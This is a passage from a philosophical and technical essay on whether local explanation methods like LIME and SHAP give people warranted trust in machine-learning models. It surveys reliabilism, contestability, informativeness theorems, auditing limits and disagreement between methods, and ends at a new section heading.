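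This definition suggests an experiment in which researchers measure how much people trust a model, secretly make the model better or worse, and measure their trust again. If people trust the model because of its polished screen design, their trust will not change when its predictions get worse, so it was unwarranted even if the model was excellent to begin with. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) therefore separates warranted trust from appropriate trust. Someone who trusts an excellent model because of its screen design has an appropriate level of trust, but that trust is unwarranted.

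Jacovi, Miller and colleagues mention a medical tool whose interface could make doctors more confident without making them significantly more accurate. An explanation can have the same effect. Suppose a moderator sees LIME charts that highlight "channel!" and "visit", finds them sensible and starts to rely more on the spam filter. If a much worse filter would have produced equally sensible charts, the moderator now trusts the filter more but has no better reason to.

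"Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence" (Jacovi et al., 2021) argues that an explanation can give people warranted trust in a model, but only if they understand the model's true reasoning and it matches what they consider good reasoning. Trust can also be warranted by the model's behaviour, as when patients trust a doctor who has a long history of correct diagnoses.

Explanations and tests can reveal the same facts about a model. A credit model might be right about 90% of homeowners and 10% of tenants. With equal numbers of each, it would be right half the time overall. An explanation that revealed the difference would show a loan officer when to rely on the model, but splitting the test results by housing status would reveal the same difference without an explanation.

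### Computational reliabilism

The philosopher Alvin Goldman held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. He compared such a process to a good espresso machine. One good cup might be luck, but if the machine that made it is reliable, the next cup is more likely to be good too.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, applied this idea to computer simulations, which go through far too many steps for a person to check. They call their version computational reliabilism. Researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is a reliable process, because then

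P(next result is right, given a reliable process) > P(next result is right, given an unreliable process that was right once by luck)

They list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- **Verification and validation:** the program solves its equations correctly, and its results match measurements of the real world.
- **Robustness analysis:** quite different models of the same thing agree. One team, for example, compared two very different simulations of an epidemic in Italy.
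- **History:** similar methods have succeeded or failed before.
- **Expert knowledge:** specialists judge the work to be sound. Durán and Formanek consider this a rather weak source on its own, because experts can be idiosyncratic.

Goldman held that people can be justified without knowing that their method is reliable. Durán and Formanek ask for more, because they also want researchers to have reasons for trusting their tests. A simulation that starts from random numbers, for example, is only as good as its random number generator, so somebody has to check the generator. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of checks ends.

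Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, extended the view to medicine. If a program that calculates chemotherapy doses is reliable, medical staff are justified in believing that its dose is right, even if they cannot follow the calculation. Whether to give the treatment is a further question. When a program predicts that a premature baby is at high risk of infection, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others, concerned about side effects, would wait for symptoms. Both groups could accept the prediction and say they were putting safety first.

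High accuracy on a test is not enough to make a system reliable. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they retrained it with random labels, it did no better than chance, so they ruled out overfitting. Durán still denies that the network's output could justify believing that a person is a criminal. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network has no connection to what researchers know about either. Durán also doubts that it would do as well on a larger and more varied set of photographs.

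Durán therefore counts three kinds of evidence: technical performance, a sound basis in scientific knowledge, and acceptance by researchers and others after debate and attempts to replicate the results. This broader standard addresses the face classifier but is much harder to apply. Durán gives no rule for weighing a high test score against a weak scientific basis, and says the right balance depends on context.

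### Human experts are opaque too

Inkeri Koskinen argues that scientists cannot take proper responsibility for the results of opaque systems. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) replies that if opacity ruled out trust, nobody could trust a scientist either. Peters gives the example of a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She can point to plaques in one region, describe her training on thousands of scans and cite her past accuracy. But she cannot report everything that happened in her brain while she looked at the scan, and something irrelevant may have influenced her without her noticing.

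In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli (2022) makes a similar comparison with public officials. A town council that bans tall buildings gives two or three reasons, such as protecting a park, and nobody expects it to explain what happened in the councillors' brains. Zerilli concludes that a short, idealised account of a machine's decision is often enough to judge whether the decision was justified, provided it also predicts the machine's behaviour.

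The comparison shows that full transparency is too much to ask, but not that a test record justifies as much trust in a network as in a person. We know a lot about how people make mistakes, and a radiologist who reads thousands of scans correctly will not mistake a paper label for a tumour. Networks can fail in ways that no person would. Peters also thinks that reliability is not enough, and that developers should work with scientists, monitor their models, and provide explanations that are plausible, consistent and sufficiently faithful.

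### Decisions that need no explanation

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, objects to the common demand that AI systems be explainable. A parent would ask a daughter to explain why she hit her brother, but not why she suddenly started to dance. Robbins thinks that an act needs explaining when it is harmful, whether a person or a machine performs it, and that many machine decisions need no explanation.

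Robbins gives the example of a program that classifies photographs of moles. If it labels a mole malignant, the patient has a biopsy. Dermatologists judge moles by eye and find it hard to say what a malignant one looks like, so it would be odd to demand more of a program that outperforms them. The program does worse on dark skin, but that is a fault in its performance, which people can find by testing it on patients with dark skin.

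Another program listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 73% for human operators, and was on average 30 seconds faster. Robbins says this program cannot cause harm, because without it the operator would be no better off. But it could cause harm, as Robbins partly admits in a footnote, because operators may stop listening for signs that the program has missed.

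Decisions about loans and prison sentences do need explanations, and Robbins would not let opaque models make those decisions. The catch in his title is that an explanation of a loan decision is useful only to someone who knows which considerations are acceptable. A bank that knows this could write those considerations into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning.

This problem is less serious than it looks. A bank can know that it must not consider race and may consider debt and income, without knowing how best to combine those two with forty other facts to predict who will repay. It could let a model learn the combination and then, provided the explanations are accurate, use them to check for forbidden factors.

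Sometimes people have to do without an explanation even though everyone involved wants one. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, model an explainer who tries one idea after another until one of them is familiar to the listener. If the explainer has N ideas, including the one that needs explaining, and the listener shares K of the others, the expected number of attempts is

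N / (K + 1)

If a listener shares 4 of 100 ideas, finding a shared one takes 20 attempts on average, compared with 5 if they share 19. A doctor with ten minutes for a patient may therefore be right to stop trying to explain and rely on the patient's trust. Truong and colleagues consider trust a poor substitute for explanation, because people who accept something on trust cannot adapt it to new problems. They also warn that language models can produce fluent but false explanations, which may lead people to stop asking for real ones.

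### Giving an explanation method its own record

Durán and Jongsma also apply their argument to explanation methods. A doctor may see an attractive heat map meant to show which parts of a picture of a mole influenced a program, but the map gives her no reason to believe it is accurate. They conclude that the method behind the map is as opaque as the program it is supposed to explain. This is overstated for LIME, whose procedure is public and whose formulas are short enough to read. But the doctor still lacks evidence that the formula describes the program accurately.

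Engineers verify software by comparing its answers with known solutions, and researchers can test LIME the same way on models whose workings they already know. They could write such a model by hand, like the two-word spam filter, or train one that people can read, as Ribeiro and colleagues did in their first test of LIME.

For larger networks, researchers can plant a clue. They might stamp a small mark on every training picture of a dog and train a network to tell dogs from cats. The network may not learn to use the mark, so they have to check by adding it to pictures of cats and seeing whether the network classifies them as dogs. Without this check, they could not tell whether LIME had missed the mark or the network had never used it, which was the difficulty with the six regions in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. The test also needs networks trained on unmarked pictures, because otherwise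 a method that always highlighted the same corner of the picture would get a perfect score.

Suppose that LIME gives the right answer for 300 such networks in a row. If it were wrong 1% of the time, the chance of this would be

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

so researchers could be fairly confident that its error rate on networks of this kind is below 1%.

### Why the record may not carry over

According to Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, a test supports trust only if the test cases match the ones people will meet later. This is hard to show for explanation methods. Researchers know how the models used in tests work because they kept them simple or planted an obvious clue. But people want explanations of complex models whose workings nobody knows, so nobody can check that these models resemble the test models in the ways that matter.

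A method's record of reliability also applies only to the settings it was tested with. In Garreau and von Luxburg's test, adding one bin eliminated LIME's explanation.

Even if a method's error rates stay the same, its answers can become less trustworthy. Suppose that a method reports that a model uses race in 90% of the cases where it does and in 10% of the cases where it doesn't. If half of the test models use race, 90% of these reports are true. If only one in twenty of the models that banks use does so, the share of true reports is

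(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32

Two out of three reports that a bank's model uses race would then be false, even though the method works as well as it did in the tests.

LIME's record of reliability also depends on what people take its explanations to mean. LIME gives the same explanation for a model that adds up the effects of its words and for a lookup table that stores the same answers. If people read the explanation as a claim about the rule the system follows, it is wrong about the table, so LIME could never score more than 50% on a set of such pairs, however many altered copies of the input it drew.

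Peters recommends several checks that do not require a known answer. Developers can mask the features that LIME highlights and see whether the model's performance drops, compare LIME with other methods such as SHAP, or add noise to the input and see whether the explanation stays the same. Masking is the best of these, because it tests the explanation against the model. Agreement between methods is weaker evidence, since LIME and SHAP both alter the input and may have the same errors. Peters also suggests comparing LIME's explanations of different models trained on the same data, but differences between these explanations prove little, because the models may work differently.

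A copy of the bank's own network, retrained with a planted clue, would be a better match than either toy models or these checks. LIME would be explaining a model of the right size and type, though the clue might still be easier to find than whatever the original network relies on.

### Inputs that nobody has tested

Kästner and Crook object more generally to relying on tests. They accept that developers should test systems rigorously before using them where mistakes are dangerous, but point out that most systems have far too many possible inputs to test them all. A black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels, barely large enough to show a handwritten digit, has 2^784 possible versions, or about 10^236. An airport weapons scanner has vastly more possible inputs, and some will come from people trying to fool it. Kästner and Crook argue that to be confident about how a system will behave in new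 situations, people also need to know how its parts work together. Their example is the image model that mistook an apple with a paper label for a phone.

A reliabilist can answer that a model can be tested adequately however many inputs are possible. A poll of a thousand people is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one, and 300 random tests bound a model's error rate equally well whether there are a million possible inputs or 10^236. But this holds only if future inputs come from the same source as the tests. Testing offers little protection against changed circumstances or a smuggler who looks for the one input in a billion that a scanner gets wrong.

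A system that works in one setting may not work in another place or at a later time. Durán mentions Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, although IBM's claims for it were reportedly exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, contrast algorithms with aspirin, which works the same way every year. They imagine a program that correctly learns to expect severe cancers in a postcode with a toxic factory. If the factory closes five years later, the program may go on sending people from that postcode for surgery they no longer need.

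Doctors who knew that the program relied on the postcode would have a reason to check it when the factory closed. This supports Kästner and Crook, since the doctors could not learn of the problem from the old test results. Knowing how a system works can therefore help people decide what to test, but they still have to test it. Véliz and colleagues think that only a randomised trial could reveal the overtreatment, because a patient who has had a harmless tumour removed looks much like one whose life the operation saved.

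The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Kästner and Crook say that knowing how a system works complements testing, and Durán and Jongsma accept such knowledge as one more sign of reliability. At one point Durán and Jongsma call transparency "necessary", though they also claim that trust doesn't require it. Véliz and colleagues note that these two statements are hard to reconcile.

The objection also applies to LIME's own record. Each test of LIME involves one model and one input, so it leaves every other input to that model, and every other model, untested.

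### People who want to contest a decision

A good record gives people a reason to trust the next decision, but someone who thinks a particular decision was wrong needs evidence about that decision. If a bank's model is right about 95% of 10,000 applicants, it is wrong about 500 people, and the 95% figure doesn't help them. Robbins gives the example of a surgeon who leaves a sponge inside a patient. It would be absurd to say that she was right to leave it there because she is the best heart surgeon in the world.

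*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contesting as getting a past decision changed. This differs from recourse, which means finding out how to get a better decision next time. Telling an applicant that she would have got the loan with a higher income shows her how to succeed later, but gives her no reason to think the bank was wrong to refuse her.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) concludes that counterfactual explanations, LIME and Anchors are all of limited value for contesting decisions. Anchors, a later method from LIME's inventors, looks for a short rule that almost guarantees the model's output. A LIME chart might show that a large debt counted against the applicant, but it does not establish that the debt isn't hers, that the model often misjudges people like her, or that the bank had no right to consider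 the debt. She would have to show one of these to have the refusal overturned.

Better access to the model's internals would not always help. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* notes that errors sometimes come from outside the model's logic. If a clerk has entered somebody else's debt in the applicant's file, the model may have processed the file correctly. A LIME chart could still help, because an applicant who has never borrowed money would notice the debt on it and ask to see her file.

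*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) goes further and argues that post-hoc explanations cannot support a real challenge to a model's output, because they have no formal connection to the reasoning behind it. That seems too strong. An applicant who can show that changing only her sex on the form reverses the decision has a serious complaint, whatever happened inside the model. Zerilli likewise imagines a prisoner who learns that a risk score counted his Hispanic heritage and his sibling's conviction for union picketing against him. Knowing this would be enough for a legal challenge. But the prisoner's case depends on the explanation being correct, and the other side's lawyers would surely ask how often the method is wrong.

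Patients may also want to question value judgments. Véliz and colleagues describe a program that recommends a course of chemotherapy. The recommendation may depend on how much pain is worth bearing for a longer life, and neither the doctor nor the patient can find out what assumption the program used. They could not learn this from a record of accurate predictions, because the patient may accept the predictions and still prefer a shorter life with less pain.

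### Conditions for trusting an explanation

The four views of what validates an explanation disagree about which conditions matter.

| Condition | Statistical fit | Tacit rule | Idealised model | Tested reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The surrogate fits well and reruns agree | Sufficient | Not sufficient | Fit needed only as far as the purpose requires | Not sufficient |
| Researchers have found the rule inside the model | Not needed | Required | Not needed | Useful evidence |
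| The explanation helps its users understand the model | Not needed | Not needed | Required | Not needed |
| The method has a good record on similar models with known answers | Not needed | Not sufficient | Useful evidence | Required |

The sharpest conflict is over a method that works, though no one knows why. Suppose it has found the planted clue in all 300 test networks, and now indicates that a similar network relies on a hospital's logo in the corner of each X-ray. A reliabilist would accept this result. Lam, who requires researchers to find the rule in the system's internals, would want them to look inside the network first. The reliabilist would then ask how often the researchers' method of inspecting networks had given the right answer.

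## Whether a local fit tells the reader anything about the model

A loan applicant already knows her result when she reads the explanation. If it lists income as a point in her favour, she will probably infer something about another case, such as that she would score higher if she earned more. Günther and colleagues argue that with a complex model, she has no sound basis for any such inference, even if the bank is honest and has calculated the explanation perfectly. They first posted the argument in August 2025 and revised it in November 2026.

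### What an explanation rules out

Their framework starts with what the reader knows before she sees a prediction or an explanation. She may know that the bank uses a decision tree with at most ten levels, or only that the model's output varies smoothly. Either way, there is a class of functions that the model could be. The model's prediction for her rules out every function that would have given her a different prediction, which leaves the set F_predict. The explanation then rules out every function in F_predict that would have received a different explanation, which leaves F_explain.

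A smaller F_explain is not enough. Suppose the model is a decision tree and the explanation is the slope of its output at the applicant's data. A tree's output is flat, with sudden steps, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. Learning that it is zero rules out only the trees with a step exactly at her data. For each tree ruled out, another remains that differs only in having the step slightly to one side, and the two would agree on any other applicants she is likely to come across.

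Günther and colleagues therefore compare the outputs that the two sets allow. Draw a random sample S of n other inputs, and list every combination of outputs on S that some function in F_predict could produce. Then do the same for F_explain. The explanation is informative if

P(F_explain allows fewer combinations on S than F_predict) > 0

In other words, there must be some chance of drawing a sample on which the explanation excludes something that the prediction left open.

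Whether an explanation tells the reader anything about the model depends on what she already knew. If she knows that the model is a straight line, the prediction for her case and the slope from the explanation give her the whole function. If she already knew the slope too, the explanation adds nothing. An explanation that merely repeated the prediction would be perfectly faithful but would also tell her nothing new.

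This standard is easy to meet, because an explanation only has to rule out a few outputs in a tiny region. The negative results are therefore strong evidence, but the positive ones are weak.

### One slope and the curvature around it

A model's gradient at an input is the list of its slopes there, one for each feature. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative if the reader knows only that the model is differentiable, meaning that it has a slope everywhere.

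The proof starts with any function that gives the right prediction for the applicant but has the wrong slope there, and any finite sample of other inputs. A small gap around the applicant almost certainly contains none of those inputs. Inside that gap, the proof replaces the function with the bank's real model and joins the two smoothly. The resulting function has the right prediction and the right slope, but its outputs on the sample are unchanged, so the explanation rules out none of those outputs.

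The same result holds for polynomials of any degree, and for straight lines with tiny wiggles added. It also holds if the slope can never exceed some limit, as long as it can change arbitrarily fast. Gradients become informative once there is a limit on the curvature too, which is the rate at which the slope changes. If the curvature is at most β, the output at a distance t from the input differs from the straight-line forecast by at most

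(β/2) × t²

Suppose a model has one feature, and at the applicant's value its output is 0.6 and its slope is 1. The straight-line forecast for a value 0.1 higher is 0.7. If the curvature is at most 2, the margin of error is 0.01, so the output must lie between 0.69 and 0.71. If the curvature may reach 200, the margin is 1, and the resulting range of −0.3 to 1.7 includes every possible probability. The gradient is still informative in the second case, but only closer to the applicant's value. At a distance of 0.01, the margin is again 0.01.

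A model that would mislead the applicant is easy to write down:

f = 0.6 + 0.02 × sin(50t)

The model's slope at t = 0 is 1 and its curvature never exceeds 50, but its output always stays between 0.58 and 0.62. An applicant who relied on the slope would expect an output of 0.7 at t = 0.1 but get 0.58.

### SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals

Günther and colleagues prove similar results for SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals. For anchors and counterfactuals, the results depend on how good the explanation is:

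- An anchor's **precision** is the share of inputs satisfying its rule, such as "income above £30,000 and no defaults", that get the same decision.
- A counterfactual is **strong** if no closer input would get a different decision, and **weak** if there is no such guarantee.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions; polynomials of any degree | Functions with limited slope and curvature; polynomials with limited degree and coefficients |
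| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 1 | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision 1 | | Trees of any depth |
| Weak counterfactual | Trees of any depth; continuous functions | Trees of limited depth; functions with limited slope, if the explanation includes the counterfactual's score |
| Strong counterfactual | | Trees of any depth; continuous functions |

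Perfect anchors and strong counterfactuals do well because each describes a whole region in which the decision stays the same. In practice, people usually get weak counterfactuals because the search methods used to find them cannot guarantee the closest one.

The result for SHAP is more surprising, because SHAP uses the model's outputs for inputs far from the applicant's. It holds because SHAP uses only the overall average output and the outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with the applicant's. A deep enough tree can match any finite sample inside tiny boxes that avoid all those inputs, so the rest of the tree can be set to produce the right SHAP values.

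Collecting more explanations does not help. The negative results hold for any finite number of them, because the patching argument works around each input separately. (For anchors, the proof requires that the rules do not overlap.)

One reason not to read too much into these theorems is that no bank uses a tree of unlimited depth. The theorems allow any depth because the reader doesn't know the real one, but she might be told it. That would help less than it seems, because a tree with 20 levels can have about a million leaves, and the proof that SHAP is informative for such trees relies on an even larger sample.

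The other is that the standard is certainty. By the same standard, a million known predictions would reveal nothing about the next one, because a sufficiently flexible function can match all million and then give any output on the next input. Yet testing a model on randomly sampled inputs does justify confidence about its average performance, whatever the function looks like. Günther and colleagues say they would like to extend the framework to conclusions that hold with high probability, and leave this for future work.

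### How far this covers LIME

The gradient theorems do not strictly cover LIME. Günther and colleagues describe LIME as one of many algorithms that compute variants of gradients, and say that many of their negative results carry over to any explanation that can be derived from the raw gradient. LIME's coefficients can't be derived from it, because they depend on the model's outputs at points some distance from the input. The theorems also cover only tabular data, so they don't apply to LIME's explanations of text and images.

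The link to gradients is closest for C-LIME, a version of LIME that adds continuous random noise to the input instead of switching features on and off. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) shows that C-LIME gives the same explanation on average as SmoothGrad, a method that averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, add that SmoothGrad approaches the plain gradient as the noise shrinks to zero. They group ordinary LIME separately, with methods that remove features.

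Fitting over a range of inputs can be an advantage. For the wiggly function above, a straight line fitted evenly from 0.1 below the input to 0.1 above it has a slope of about −0.06 and is never off by more than 0.03 within that range. The gradient was misleading there, but a LIME-style fit would correctly suggest that changing the feature makes little difference.

The patching argument still works when the neighbourhood is wide. LIME's coefficients are weighted averages of the model's outputs. Given any rival function and a finite sample, we can build a patched function that matches the rival in a tiny region around each sampled input and the real model everywhere else. Its averages are almost the same as the model's, and a small correction away from the sample makes them equal. If this is right, LIME's coefficients are also uninformative about unrestricted continuous functions, unless the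 fit is perfect, in which case they describe a whole region as a perfect anchor does. Günther and colleagues do not prove this.

On/off features are different because there are only finitely many copies. In the two-word spam filter, a reader who knows the prediction of 0.9, the coefficients of 0.5 and 0.4, and the closeness weights can work out that the other three outputs must be

- t + 0.1 with only the first word,
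- t with only the second, and
- 0.4 − t with neither,

for some t between 0 and 0.4. The explanation is therefore informative, since it leaves one unknown number instead of three. It does not reveal how the words combine. At t = 0.4 their effects simply add up, while the real filter has t = 0.2 and a strong interaction. If LIME also reports the R-squared of 0.84, the reader can work out that t is 0.2 and knows every output. A message of fifty words has so many versions that fifty coefficients and an R-squared barely begin to narrow down the outputs.

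Han and colleagues prove a further limit that applies to any width. If a simple formula fits a complex model well in one neighbourhood, there is always another neighbourhood where the formula's worst error is at least as large as the gap between the model and the best simple formula for all inputs. They conclude that it is futile to look for the best explanation without first specifying a neighbourhood.

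### Predicting which way the output will move

People often use explanations to answer specific questions. An applicant may want to know whether a higher income would raise her score, and a hospital may want to know whether its model responds to a watermark on an X-ray. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) treats each question as a test in which the user sees the number that a method gives a feature and must decide between two hypotheses, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls".

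They measure success by sensitivity, the chance of detecting an effect that is there, and specificity, the chance of correctly reporting that there is none. Both figures are for the worst case among all the models the user might be facing. For SHAP, integrated gradients and every other method with two common properties, they prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the explanation and tosses a coin does equally well.

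The two properties are completeness and linearity. A complete method gives the features numbers that add up to the output minus the average output over some comparison group. A linear method treats each feature separately if the model does. A model whose only feature is income shows the problem with completeness. If an applicant's output is 0.7 and the average is 0.5, income must get +0.2, whether the output is rising, falling or flat at her level of income. Bilodeau and colleagues show that with more features, a flexible model can still have any attribution alongside any behaviour near the input.

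Such mistakes could affect patients. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took SHAP values near zero as a sign that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the measure of survival. Their theorem shows that SHAP values near zero do not justify that conclusion.

LIME is not complete, since its formula can miss the model's output even at the input itself, so the theorem does not apply to it. Bilodeau and colleagues did test a version of LIME, however. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and checked the methods' answers by changing features and running the networks again. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing almost everywhere. LIME and the plain gradient sometimes did much better on the five tabular datasets, but every method was about as good as guessing on the three image datasets. The image result is weak evidence about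 ordinary LIME, because their version used continuous noise, only 100 copies, and single pixels as features instead of patches.

They advise deciding on the question and then testing it directly by running the model on many changed inputs. They calculate that, if the output can never change faster than the input, about 20,000 runs would detect with over 90% probability, and with no false alarms, whether changing ten pixels by up to 5% can move the output by at least 1%. By the same reasoning, a single feature would take about five runs. This method also assumes that the model is smooth, since a model whose output could jump anywhere might respond only between the tested values.

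### Checking explanations from outside

An applicant can't run the bank's model 20,000 times. She has only one decision and one explanation. Companies can manipulate explanations to make their models look harmless. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) ask whether a group of applicants could pool their decisions and explanations and check the explanations against one another.

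Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe a local explanation as a region around an applicant plus a simple rule that is supposed to match the model inside it. A group of applicants who pool their decision letters can check the rule by counting how often it gets the decisions of others in the same region wrong. This works only if the group includes other applicants in that region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of letters needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is the share of all applicants who fall in the smallest region. With too few letters, any auditing method has at least a one-in-three chance of being badly wrong for some model and set of explanations.

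The regions can be extremely small. In one of their examples, the data lie on three spheres, one inside another, and the model gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. They prove that a linear explanation at a point on the outer sphere must either be wrong about at least a sixth of its region, or cover at most

3^(1 − d)

of the data, where d is the number of features. With 10 features that is about one applicant in 20,000, and with 20 features it is one in 1.2 billion. No bank has enough customers for that audit. This example is artificial, but the authors think that image explanations are just as narrow in practice, because the linear formula for one photograph would hardly work for any other.

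The result is less discouraging for simple tables, where large regions make auditing feasible. The difficulty comes from having to wait for applicants who fall in the right region. An auditor who could run the model on inputs of their own choosing could test as many as they liked in any region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore see more access for an independent auditor as the only way forward. They add that passing this audit is necessary but not sufficient for trusting the explanations, since an explanation can match the model nearby and still mislead in some other way.

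### When methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had seen methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One recalled that bankruptcy was a reason to refuse a loan in one explanation and a reason to approve it in another.

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP, on four datasets. For a network that sorted news stories by topic, they compared the 11 most important words in each explanation. For most pairs of methods, fewer than a tenth of these words had the same rank in both. LIME and SHAP agreed much more on photographs, where both scored the same few patches. Their rank correlation was 0.90 (1 means identical rankings). Two gradient-based methods that scored every pixel had a correlation of 0.001.

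Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people who use post-hoc explanation methods. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know how to choose.

Disagreement between explanations doesn't prove that any of them is false. In the model 3a + b, with a = 1 and b = 10, the gradient ranks a first because its slope is 3 and b's is 1. A popular variant multiplies each slope by the feature's value, which gives 3 for a and 10 for b, so it ranks b first. Both rankings are correct because the gradient measures the effect of adding one unit, while the variant measures each feature's share of the total. Han and colleagues show that eight popular methods, including LIME, all fit a simple formula to the model and differ only in the neighbourhood they use and how they measure the error.

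This defends the methods but not the way people use them. Someone who reads a chart as "the most important words" has not chosen between those questions, and may not know there was a choice. Some of the variation also comes from sampling error rather than from different questions. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports that SHAP's explanations can change substantially between runs on the same model, even when the model is very confident.

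### When equally accurate models get different explanations

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) kept the explanation method, SHAP, fixed and varied the model. The study trained four models built from decision trees and one linear model, logistic regression, on each of 24 datasets. The five models' average accuracies ranged from 0.79 to 0.83. The study then made 93,510 pairwise comparisons of their SHAP explanations, using only inputs on which all five models made the same decision.

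| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Comparisons with a rank correlation below 0.5 | 35.4% |
| Comparisons with at least one different feature in the top three | 76.8% |
| Average correlation, two tree-based models | 0.676 |
| Average correlation, a tree-based model and logistic regression | 0.415 |

A tree-based model and a logistic regression model both rated some defendants in the COMPAS data high-risk, but for those defendants the tree-based model gave the most weight to prior convictions and the logistic regression model gave the most to age. A defendant could receive either explanation, depending on which model the developers chose.

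Thackshanaramana attributes the disagreement mainly to the type of model, since trees can represent interactions between features and linear models can't. The evidence is good for trees and linear models but weaker for neural networks. The average correlation between two neural networks was only 0.55, barely higher than the 0.51 between a neural network and a tree-based model.

Not all of this counts against the explanations. The models agreed only on a yes-or-no decision about one input, and they could behave very differently on other inputs. In Günther and colleagues' terms, all five were in F_predict, and an informative explanation is supposed to tell such models apart. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) likewise argues that explanations of models in a Rashomon set (a group of models that make similar predictions) should differ if the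 models reach their decisions differently and match if they don't.

By that standard, it can be worrying when LIME explains different models the same way. When Thackshanaramana repeated the comparison with LIME on five of the datasets, the gap between the two kinds of pairs shrank from 0.261 to 0.078. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) examined 27 models of wine quality from two different families, and LIME gave them all the same top feature on nearly every test input. The paper suggests that the models did rely on the same feature, which is plausible for such a simple dataset. But SHAP found some variation among the same models, so LIME may have been too coarse to pick up real differences.

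Disagreement between equally accurate models is a serious problem for people who want to learn about the world from a model. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) treats it as established that equally accurate models of gene activity point to different genes. A biologist looking for the cause of a disease cannot tell from one model's explanation which genes to study.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are closely correlated, no ranking of them can be both faithful to each model and the same across equally good models. A computer has checked the proof. Suppose a dataset records height in both centimetres and inches, and one model uses the centimetres while an equally good one uses the inches. A faithful ranking has to put a different column first for each model. The only way to avoid this is to leave the two columns unranked. Closely correlated features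 are very common in real data.

### Reporting how smooth the model is

Defenders of the statistical view can accept nearly all of this. A statistician would not publish an average without a margin of error, and the theorems show what the equivalent is for a local explanation. Günther and colleagues themselves recommend an extended explanation that consists of the gradient, a radius r, and a bound δ on how fast the gradient changes within that radius. They prove that it is informative even for a class of functions where the gradient alone is not. An applicant who read "slope 1, radius 0.2, δ = 2" could work out the range from 0.69 to 0.71 without knowing anything else about the model.

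Testing alone can't establish a true δ, because the model's output may vary between any two tested values. Somebody has to derive δ from the model's structure, which gives up LIME's advantage of needing only inputs and outputs. For a single decision tree, the depth is easy to read off. Many neural networks are harder, because their output consists of flat pieces and the slope changes abruptly where they join. The bank would have to show that there is no join within the radius. Developers can also train a network so that its slope never exceeds a limit, which makes some counterfactuals informative, but not gradients.

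The bank could run a less demanding check if it were willing to give up certainty. It could fit LIME's formula as usual, then draw 300 fresh copies of the applicant's data from the same neighbourhood and compare the formula with the model on each. If no error were larger than 0.05, the bank could be fairly confident, as with the 300 test networks, that fewer than 1% of such copies have a larger one, however jagged the model might be. Han and colleagues note that, to their knowledge, LIME software doesn't set aside any copies for testing. It computes R-squared on the same copies it uses to fit the formula.

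I think this kind of check is the best answer to Günther and colleagues, because it requires no assumptions about the model. But it supports only a claim about most copies. If the applicant wants to know about one particular change, such as earning £2,000 more, the bank should run the model with that change.

### Settling the matter for one model

For a given model, the dispute is about whether a reader can predict its behaviour better with the explanation than without it. Without it, she would naturally guess that a slightly changed input will get the same output as before. So the bank can compare the surrogate's errors with the errors of this simple guess on fresh, slightly changed copies of the input.

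Within 0.1 of the input, predictions from the wiggly function's gradient are wrong by up to 0.12, while predicting no change is never wrong by more than 0.02. LIME does much better on the spam filter.

| Message | Filter's output | Error of LIME's formula | Error of guessing 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both words | 0.9 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Only the first | 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.6 |
| Only the second | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.7 |
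| Neither | 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.7 |

LIME's formula is clearly worth having here. The comparison could give a different result for another message or a row of a table, so the bank would have to repeat it.

The altered copies also have to resemble the changes the reader has in mind. An applicant considering asking for a small pay rise learns little from a test on copies with random incomes. If a mistake would be dangerous, or someone may be searching for a rare failure, the developers need a proven limit on how fast the output can change, which may require a simpler model.

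## Whether rules can be found inside neural networks

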